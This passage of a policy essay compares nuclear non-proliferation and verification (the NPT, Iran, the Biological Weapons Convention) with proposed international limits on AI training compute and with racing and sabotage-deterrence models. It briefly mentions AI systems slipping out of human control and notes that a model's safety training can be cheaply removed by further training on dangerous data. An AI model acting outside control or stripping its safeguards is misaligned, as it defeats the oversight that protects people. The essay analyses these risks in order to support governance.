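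In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against selling nuclear technology to countries without full safeguards, so India could buy civilian technology while keeping its bombs. Supporters pointed to India's good record of not passing weapons technology to others. Countries that had given up weapons to get the same civilian technology had reason to question what they had gained.

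Governments have also seen some countries attacked after they disarmed. Ukraine returned Soviet warheads to Russia in the 1990s, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya abandoned its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader. Neither country had given up a usable deterrent, since Russia had kept the launch codes for Ukraine's missiles and Libya was years from a bomb. North Korean officials nevertheless cited Libya as a reason not to disarm.

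### Iran, bombed and uninspected

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970. An opposition group exposed a secret enrichment site there in 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and several rounds of sanctions followed. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted close monitoring and a 3.67 percent limit on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year.

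The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent by June 2025. At 60 percent, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Most of the enrichment needed to reach weapons grade was already done. In the earlier example of 140 atoms of natural uranium, a plant must remove about 139 atoms to reach weapons grade, and at 60 percent less than one of those is left to remove.

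On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing the next day, and the United States soon joined, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost every day before the strikes. Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since.

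The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Negotiators had 60 days, which could be extended, to reach a final deal. But the memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war, and talks were still deadlocked on 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

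On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and their vetoes in the Council make the step largely symbolic, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). A spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry replied that the so-called non-compliance stems from the American and Israeli attacks, Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports. That can't be true of the original finding, which the board made a day before the bombing, but the argument is stronger as a defence of what Iran has done since.

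At a board meeting in November, Iran, Russia and China declared that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran had credible guarantees, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany insisted that no country may suspend safeguards on its own. In a statement quoted by Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, the four governments noted that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said no technical obstacle prevents access. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The treaty allows a country to withdraw in response to extraordinary events, but Iran wants to remain a member while refusing most inspections.

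Iran may still leave the treaty. Iranian lawmakers have registered ten proposals for withdrawal, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that in November the head of parliament's national security committee said members would quickly pass a law once the country's leadership decided to withdraw. The foreign ministry said the leadership had made no such decision.

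The IAEA told its members on 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a gap in monitoring, not evidence that Iran is building a bomb. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent remains at one site, enough for four weapons after further enrichment, but nobody outside Iran can check. It also doesn't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared just before the 2025 attacks. The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale, but it also left inspectors without knowledge of where the uranium is. Whether the bombing reduced the danger depends on what Iran does with this material, which inspectors used to check almost daily.

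### The 2026 review conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), this was the first time three consecutive conferences had failed.

The immediate dispute was over one sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused to accept the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw there was no consensus and never put the document forward.

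Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes, because a regional dispute caused each of the last three failures. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament. The drafts support Chatham House's explanation. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that, before the final day, negotiators had removed or weakened calls for a successor to New START, criticism of growing arsenals, and a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. If Iran had given way, members would have adopted a document with few demands on the nuclear powers.

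The review conference's failure didn't change any country's legal duties, and the treaty still has 191 parties by the UN's count. Members won't hold another review conference until 2031. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other countries would keep their promises if the nuclear powers neglected their own.

### Restraint on unequal terms

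The NPT shows that a binding limit on a dual-use technology can slow its spread for decades without blocking most civilian use. Members that cheated had to work in secret, which was slow and expensive. Inspectors or foreign intelligence agencies usually caught them before they had a bomb. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state and later built a bomb.

The treaty's unequal terms have driven few countries out, but they have made the rules harder to strengthen. Brazil, for example, has refused the Additional Protocol and argues that the nuclear powers should make progress on disarmament before others accept new duties. The gap that Iraq exposed in 1991 therefore remains in some countries with advanced nuclear industries.

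The NPT did least to limit the most destructive arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 40,000 warheads between them when they signed it, and by 1986 their combined total had grown by more than half. Today the United States and Russia hold about 90 percent of the world's warheads. If nuclear war could end humanity, most of that danger comes from countries that the treaty allows to keep their weapons.

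*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) models its proposed limits on AI training partly on the NPT and the IAEA, with advanced chips in the role of uranium. An AI treaty that copied the NPT by letting today's leading powers continue while everyone else abstained might keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and small states, but it would not stop the leading powers from building a superintelligence they couldn't control. A prohibition that bound those powers too would be closer to Baruch's 1946 proposal, and its supporters would have to persuade either the country that was ahead or the one that was behind to stop first.

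## Where the analogy fails: what inspectors can count and see

People who want an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty usually substitute chips for uranium. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could buy large numbers of the best chips only after showing that it follows agreed security practices. Such a treaty could work only if inspectors could find, count and date the things it limits. The table compares what inspectors can learn about nuclear items and their AI counterparts.

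| Object | What shows from outside | What inspectors can count on site | What they can date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Stray particles near a plant | Weight, within a margin of error | Roughly when someone separated plutonium |
| AI chips | Nothing distinctive | Individual chips | Manufacture, from factory records |
| Enrichment plant | Sometimes buildings or stray particles | Centrifuges, and how enriched the product is | Construction, from satellite images |
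| Large data centre | Heat, cooling equipment and power lines | Chips and electricity use | Construction, from satellite images |
| Underground nuclear test | Tremors and sometimes radioactive gas | Each explosion | The explosion, to within seconds |
| Training run | At most, long and steady use of power | Operations, if the logs are genuine | Start and end, from the same logs |
| Warhead | Nothing at a distance | Warheads on a missile | Movements of missiles, from data the parties exchange |
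| Model weights | Nothing | Only the copies that someone declares | Nothing reliable |

### Fissile material and chips

According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Inspectors can therefore monitor most of the danger by tracking the material. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which helps inspectors. Centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can pick up with a cotton cloth. Chemists can also work out when plutonium was separated by measuring how much americium has built up in it, because one form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate. The IAEA used this method in 1992 to work out that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

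AI chips are harder for customs officers to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, as Sastry and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and they could number each one and record its first buyer. Sastry and colleagues also point out that a chip does the processing, whereas uranium is the material being processed. That makes a chip more like a centrifuge. A chip can do harmless work one week and train a forbidden model the next without any visible change.

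Physics sets how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can use 8 kg as a threshold. No such amount exists for chips. At the rate in the draft compute treaty, where 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips take five years to perform 10^24 operations, a training run the size of GPT-4's needs about 6,400 H100s for three months. If the world had 10 million of these chips and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the missing 100,000 could do that run in six days.

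### Enrichment plants and data centres

Large data centres are easier to find than enrichment plants. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on roughly 100 kilowatts, and several countries have built enrichment plants in secret. The 6,400 chips in the example would need about 9 megawatts. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), infrared sensors can also detect the heat from such chips at a distance.

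Once inspectors are inside, a nuclear plant is easier to check than a data centre. The plant makes one product, and inspectors can measure how enriched it is. A data centre may serve shoppers, scientists and intelligence agencies on the same day. Ansari says that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling or molecular simulations, and that nobody has published how often such readings would raise false alarms.

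Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against users trying to hide their activity. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs were training runs, and the software classified 95 percent of each kind correctly, it would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs.

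### Test explosions and training runs

A nuclear test causes a tremor that other countries can detect, and the test ban network detected all six tests that North Korea announced. A training run sends no comparable signal across borders, so monitors would need records from the data centre. But while a nuclear test is over before anyone can detect and interrupt it, a training run takes weeks or months, and Daley points out that monitors could collect evidence before the model is finished.

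Nuclear measurements also give inspectors better evidence of what they are inspecting than AI measurements do. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and the two looked alike in their canisters. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal a harmful system before it does harm. Counting the operations in a training run measures the run's size, but not what the model can do.

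Nuclear inspectors can't measure everything either. Brundage observes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the United States and Israel seemed to disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, even though people generally agreed on most of the facts.

### Copies and better methods

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the superpowers destroy a missile and know it was gone. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a file. A trillion of them at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a pack of cards. A developer could delete the file in front of inspectors, but they couldn't tell whether another copy existed. They also couldn't reliably tell when the model was trained. The latest events it can describe might suggest a date, but wouldn't prove that training ended before a ban began.

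Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, because anyone who has the weights has the finished product. The closest nuclear case is Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft of centrifuge designs, but a country with stolen designs still has to build the plant and enrich the uranium. Running a released model still takes chips, though far fewer than training it did. A model with a trillion weights would fit in the memory of about 16 H100s.

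Better methods also weaken a fixed ceiling. If they halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after five years a developer who stayed exactly at the ceiling could achieve what would take 32 times as much computing power today. To prevent this, governments would have to halve the ceiling every year, from 10^24 operations to about 3 × 10^22 after five years, and inspect smaller and smaller computers.

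Nuclear technology has improved too, but much more slowly. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity of the enrichment plants they replaced, which made secret enrichment easier. Critics did not ask the IAEA to cut its thresholds for bomb-ready material to about an eighth of their level until some fifty years after the first bomb, whereas a compute ceiling would need a cut that large after three years.

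Stopping the research behind these improvements would be hard. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need bigger, more visible machines. Daley adds that a finished model can gain new abilities without another training run if it uses more computing power to reason about each problem.

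### Two kinds of nuclear inspection

Panda and James McKeon, who have experience in nuclear weapons policy, wrote in September 2026 that AI thinkers often treat two kinds of verification as interchangeable. The IAEA checks activity inside a state to confirm that its civilian nuclear programme is in fact civilian. Arms control verification lets states check whether others are keeping to an agreed limit. It ranges from intrusive inspections, as under the INF Treaty, to sensors far from any test site.

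A 2026 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology confuses these two kinds of verification. It explains that non-proliferation required rivals to verify the number of warheads and know whether a nuclear device was for a weapon or a power plant. Counting warheads was a problem for Washington and Moscow, not for the IAEA, which checked power plants and has never counted either country's warheads.

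Belfield's plan has a subtler version of this problem. It follows the safeguards model, in which countries accept checks in return for technology, but it builds on American export controls meant chiefly to limit what China can buy or build. The Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't restrain a rival great power in that way, because it let the Soviet Union keep its weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* better separates the two tasks, using chip controls mainly against rogue groups and relying on deterrence to restrain great powers.

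A treaty that capped American and Chinese training runs would have to set limits between rivals, as New START did, and have inspectors check them in commercial plants, as the IAEA does. The nuclear powers set a partial precedent when they offered to let the IAEA inspect their own commercial plants, because other countries feared that safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Those inspections reassured competitors, but they didn't limit anyone's arsenal. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* assesses 24 of the agency's tools separately for possible use on AI, a more careful approach than copying the whole agency.

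### Why access is dangerous to grant

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have tried to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their account, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The two sides can agree only if the least access that would expose cheating is no more than the most that a state can safely allow.

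For missile silos, *m* was small. The silos were large, fixed and easy to recognise, so satellites could count them without the other side's help. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast silos with biotechnology, where a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector would have to look closely at the work to tell which, and might learn valuable commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

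Daley places the largest AI data centres between these cases. Satellites can find the building, but checking whether a training run stayed below a limit may require information about how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. A rival could use that information to learn how quickly a country can expand its computing power, which sites do military work, and how a leading company trains its models.

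### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that progress on one part of verifying AI limits can make another part worse. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. The agreement forbids undeclared runs above that size but doesn't cap AI. He assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises and that neither expects a small lead to bring lasting dominance.

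Suppose American companies report each month how much computing power they have used. Chinese analysts then get a better AI system and use it to combine the reports with satellite images, electricity data and job advertisements. They are now more likely to notice a secret training run, but they can also estimate when the next American model will be ready and learn more from old reports. American officials respond by reporting less. China is then less certain that the United States is complying, so Chinese officials who never liked the agreement demand visits to the data centres. Visits would expose even more, so the Americans become still more reluctant to share information.

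Technical progress can't end this argument by itself, because politicians decide how much doubt to accept, as they did in 1963 when they argued over whether to have three inspections or seven. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents can cite any imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

No such agreement exists, so Daley is describing how governments might behave. Better technology has sometimes made arms control easier. As seismologists learned to recognise smaller explosions from far away, verifying a test ban required fewer visits by inspectors. Daley's argument is more convincing for monitoring that relies on information from inside a working data centre than for satellite monitoring.

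Daley suggests several ways to slow the cycle. Monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the systems collected. Scientists from both countries should test these systems together before negotiators fix their positions. Monitoring should also happen during training, because finding a forbidden model after someone has copied it is too late. Daley admits nobody knows whether it is possible to separate compliance evidence from other information as well as necessary against a determined state.

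### What exists and what is missing

Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, is more hopeful about limits on very large training runs. He would require the chips to keep a record that shows any tampering, and have inspectors check the chips. He argues that, with enough preparation, the likely objections would be no harder to overcome than ones nuclear negotiators faced. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. The IAEA also began with research reactors and took decades to build its current, wider powers.

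Governments would first need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an initial system that is easy to strengthen later. Cryptography may help with secrecy. Lawfare describes techniques that would let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. This could show that a declared training run followed the rules, but not that there were no undeclared runs.

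More recent work gives a better idea of what is ready. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six mostly independent ways to monitor the use of thousands of chips over several months. Three depend on people and three on technology. The table combines their findings with those of Ansari and Scher.

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
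|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Secret projects and false declarations | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Chips and hours used at one company | Companies already collect them |
| Power and heat monitoring | Large groups of chips | Usable for rough detection |
| Devices attached to chips or their network | Whether declared work matches actual use | Much of the technology is unbuilt or untested |
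| Meters inside chips | Number of operations | No working prototype |
| Automatic review of research code | Forbidden research at known laboratories | Similar tools find software bugs; inspectors can't yet confirm that every program goes through review |

Ansari concludes that the technologies a treaty needs most are the least developed. Meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become common. If chipmakers started at the beginning of 2027, the meters would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari thinks they would offer little protection against a hostile user.

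Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford are more optimistic, arguing in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Governments would install monitoring hardware and build a shared data centre that both sides trust. Some monitoring devices can work with existing chips, which could speed this up. But Baker and colleagues warn that people could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

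Scher, whose institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence, asks whether governments could also verify a ban on some AI research. He lists 28 methods, though he says five aren't verification in the usual sense. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to make interviews and rewards for whistleblowers practical. The hardest problem is a secret data centre. It would become more serious if AI systems could do the research themselves, because a hidden project would no longer need many human experts who might talk.

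### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, shows what can happen when rivals ban a dual-use technology without a way to check compliance. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile microbes and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The convention provides for no routine inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and saw little military value in them, so it didn't insist on stronger verification.

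The Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme soon after signing. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made medicines and vaccines, did much of the work. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

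Western governments learned how large the programme was after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that seemed designed for weapons work, but their hosts denied it. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the following year. Countries later negotiated over adding inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls. Inspections might not have caught the Soviet programme anyway, because the experts who visited in 1991 saw the equipment but could not prove what it was for.

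AI resembles biology more than nuclear technology in most respects. Microbes are the closest counterpart to a copied model because they multiply, so a stolen sample can become a stockpile. In both fields, permitted and forbidden research also use much the same equipment. The main exception is training the largest models, which requires thousands of scarce chips and megawatts of power. Training on that scale is closer to the nuclear case, and inspectors would have a reasonable chance of detecting serious cheating on a treaty.

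That exception may not last. If better methods halve the computing power needed each year, a training run that takes 6,400 H100s today would take 200 in five years and about six in ten years. A treaty based on counting chips would then delay the danger, but it couldn't prevent it indefinitely unless governments also restricted research. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful for finding secret research, though Pasechnik didn't defect until about 15 years after the Soviet programme began expanding.

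## Where the analogy fails: interests, actors and timing

A country can keep thousands of nuclear warheads for decades without killing anyone, because a nuclear war starts only if someone fires them. An AI system that its builders couldn't control would be dangerous as soon as it was running, and it would endanger the builders as much as their enemies.

### When building it is the danger

Nuclear weapons can also go off through accidents and false alarms, but even then the danger comes from keeping them ready to fire. In 1942 Teller raised the nuclear danger most like loss of control, that a single explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but physicists could rule it out by calculation.

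In one way, this difference should make restraint easier. Unlike a bomb, an uncontrollable AI system can't protect its owner from attack. A government convinced that the next system would kill its own citizens would stop building it even without a treaty. It would also need less trust in a rival's good intentions, because it could rely on the rival's wish to survive.

In other ways, restraint is harder with AI. A president who orders a nuclear launch knows what will follow, whereas a developer who starts a training run expects a useful product. The threat of retaliation can't deter an accident that a confident developer doesn't expect. The limit also has to apply to building the system, when each step still brings benefits. Kluth adds that the game theory of the Cold War assumed humans making decisions about a technology with no aims of its own. AI systems might become players themselves,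 without the human instinct to avoid catastrophe.

AI that helped someone design a plague would be closer to the nuclear case, because a person would have to choose to use it.

### The temptation to break an agreement

Suppose two countries have agreed not to build superintelligence, and one of them considers breaking the agreement. It gains G if all goes well and loses X if catastrophe follows, which has probability p. Breaking the agreement pays on average when

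(1 − p)·G > p·X, or p < G / (G + X)

If X is nine times G, the threshold is 10 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, the country keeps the agreement out of self-interest. At 1 percent, it gains 0.9 G on average by breaking the agreement.

Restraint is therefore not self-enforcing when the probability of catastrophe is low, yet the agreement may still be well worth having. The United States has about one twenty-fifth of the world's people, so if X counts only American losses, the loss to the whole world is about 225 times G. Even if safety were the agreement's only benefit to other countries, the world as a whole would be better off if the United States held back whenever the risk was above about 0.4 percent. Between 0.4 and 10 percent, the United States has an incentive to take a risk that is bad for the world as a whole.

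A penalty can remove the temptation to violate the limits, but it has to be larger when the danger is smaller. An expected penalty of about 0.22 G is enough at a risk of 8 percent, but it has to be about 0.91 G at 1 percent. If the other side would detect only half of all violations, the penalty itself must be twice as large, or about 1.8 G at a risk of 1 percent. Few arms treaties have included the threat of a penalty that severe.

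Safety research can add to the temptation to break the agreement. If it lowers the risk from 12 to 8 percent, a country that would have kept the agreement now breaks it, and the world faces an 8 percent risk it would otherwise have avoided. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2022 model of technology races, in which safety investment sometimes increased the overall danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

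### Disagreement, and rivals who race anyway

The model assumes that everyone agrees on p. If developers disagree, the most optimistic one may decide for all of them, a problem that Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose the true risk is 15 percent, but each developer has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly putting it below 10 percent and going ahead. With five developers who judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. With 20, it is 88 percent. A law helps because it doesn't leave the decision to each developer's own estimate.

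The model also assumes that the rival country keeps its promise. If the rival is going to race anyway, holding back no longer avoids the danger. The table shows a country's best choice in three cases, all with G = 1, X = 9, a loss of 1 if a successful rival wins the race, and equal chances of winning if both countries race.

| Risk if one races / if both race | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | Name of the game |
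|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 6% | Race (+0.5 instead of 0) | Race (−0.54 instead of −1.4) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% / 25% | Hold back (0 instead of −1) | Race (−2.25 instead of −2.6) | Stag hunt |
| 5% / 40% | Race (+0.5 instead of 0) | Hold back (−1.4 instead of −3.6) | Chicken |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both countries race although both would do better if neither did, so an agreement needs penalties. In the stag hunt, each country wants to hold back as long as the other does, so each mainly needs reliable evidence of what the other is doing. Without that evidence, a country may race even at a 25 percent risk of catastrophe. In chicken, each country wants the other to give way, and both may face disaster if neither does.

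Kluth thinks the prisoner's dilemma may be too optimistic a model for AI, because rivals who play it repeatedly can learn to cooperate, as the superpowers did. He fears that the AI race is closer to chicken, and hopes that the United States and China can turn it into a stag hunt. Repetition helps only if there is a next round, and a decisive victory or extinction would prevent one.

Governments can also be wrong about whether a rival is racing. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany might be building an atomic bomb. In 1942, German officials gave up on producing one during the war. American investigators had good evidence of this by the end of 1944, but the American project continued. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret.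 His fear was reasonable in 1939, but it was a mistake to continue the project after the reason for starting it was gone.

### Mutual vulnerability and the hope of a lead

In the temptation model, nuclear deterrence works well because p, the probability of catastrophe, is high. Deterrence depends mainly on second-strike capability, according to an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks. This is a country's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. A leader considering a surprise attack on such a country faces a probability of catastrophe close to 1, far above any plausible threshold. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the guests, cautions that deterrence doesn't end coercion, competition or even the risk of war.

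Loss of control would also make both sides vulnerable, since a rogue American system could kill people in China and vice versa. But nobody can demonstrate that danger as plainly as the threat of retaliation from missile submarines, and each government can believe its own developers will be more careful.

Many officials expect to win instead. Kluth quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, says the United States is publicly committed to winning the race. China's premier, Li Qiang, responded in July 2025 with an action plan for global AI governance, but Kluth doubts that Beijing can slow down while it is slightly behind.

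Hope of a lead raises G, so a country will accept a higher risk. If G grew from a ninth of X to a third of it, the threshold would rise from 10 to 25 percent. It therefore matters greatly whether a lead would last. Suppose one country is six months ahead and capabilities double every four months. Its systems are about 2.8 times as capable as its rival's. If the leader's systems did AI research that cut its doubling time to two months while the rival's stayed at four, the ratio would reach about 23 after a year. If the rival could copy the leader's methods, most of that advantage would disappear.

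The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. According to Hatz, Toby Ord concluded from its history that key ideas would leak to rival AI teams even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos. He expects those teams to stay close behind, which would leave the leader little time for safety research. The monopoly also gave the United States little control over events. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

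In an interview published with the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby, citing nuclear history, suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising. The only wartime use of nuclear weapons did come when just one country had them. However, parity helps only against deliberate attack. It may increase the risk of losing control of AI, because two closely matched developers have more reason to cut corners on safety than one with a comfortable lead.

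Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability between them would look like. For nuclear weapons, that understanding took two decades and several crises to develop.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang try to create mutual vulnerability without waiting for agreement on the danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and, if that failed, by attacking data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. They think governments would consider such sabotage anyway, and should make clear in advance what would provoke it.

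Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reply in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that governments may not see a rival's progress clearly or know when to act, and that sabotage might not stop a project for long. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the parallel with mutual assured destruction in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, so both sides are safe if neither attacks. MAIM requires one side to attack first, over work that the other may regard as ordinary research.

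A further difficulty is that losing a few data centres is a weak deterrent when the prize is dominance over the world. In the temptation model, sabotage that stops a project also removes its danger, so the country building it loses only its investment and whatever other damage the attack does. At a 1 percent risk, a completed project is worth 0.9 G on average. If a wrecked one would cost the country 0.1 G, trying is worthwhile unless its rivals' sabotage would succeed at least nine times in ten.

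Sabotage may delay a programme, as Israeli and American attacks on nuclear plants sometimes have. But the bombing of Iran left inspectors unable to locate some of its uranium, and a country that expected attacks on its data centres would have good reason to hide them or move them underground. MAIM could support a treaty by giving each side a reason to prefer inspections to attacks, but it is a poor substitute for one.

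### Companies instead of governments

Governments designed and built nuclear weapons, and still control them. AI comes mainly from private companies with strong commercial motives, which develop it faster than governments can regulate it, and people use it in almost every part of the economy. Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, stress this difference in a September 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. The Azerbaijani site Minval published the essay in Russian.

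AI's civilian uses make it politically harder to limit than nuclear warheads. Warheads had no use outside the armed forces, so the superpowers could cap them without taking anything away from shoppers or hospitals. A company might sell the same AI system to banks, drug researchers and armies, and a limit on its abilities would affect them all.

A company also counts losses differently from a government. Suppose a risky product could either double a company's value or bankrupt it. The shareholders' G and X are then equal, so they gain on average if the risk of disaster is below 50 percent, because they can't lose more than the company is worth, however many other people are harmed. Their interests would be closer to everyone else's in an extinction, since they would die too, but a disaster that killed a million strangers would leave an enormous gap between their losses and society's.

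In her article for War on the Rocks, a national security website, Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Both make decisions that could affect millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The head of an AI company has no democratic mandate and answers mainly to investors. Gibbons concludes that rules must cover every developer.

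She also compares the two fields on surety, the American military's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Armed forces guard warheads and fit them with mechanisms to prevent unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their products widely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that people can cheaply remove a model's safety training by training it further on dangerous data.

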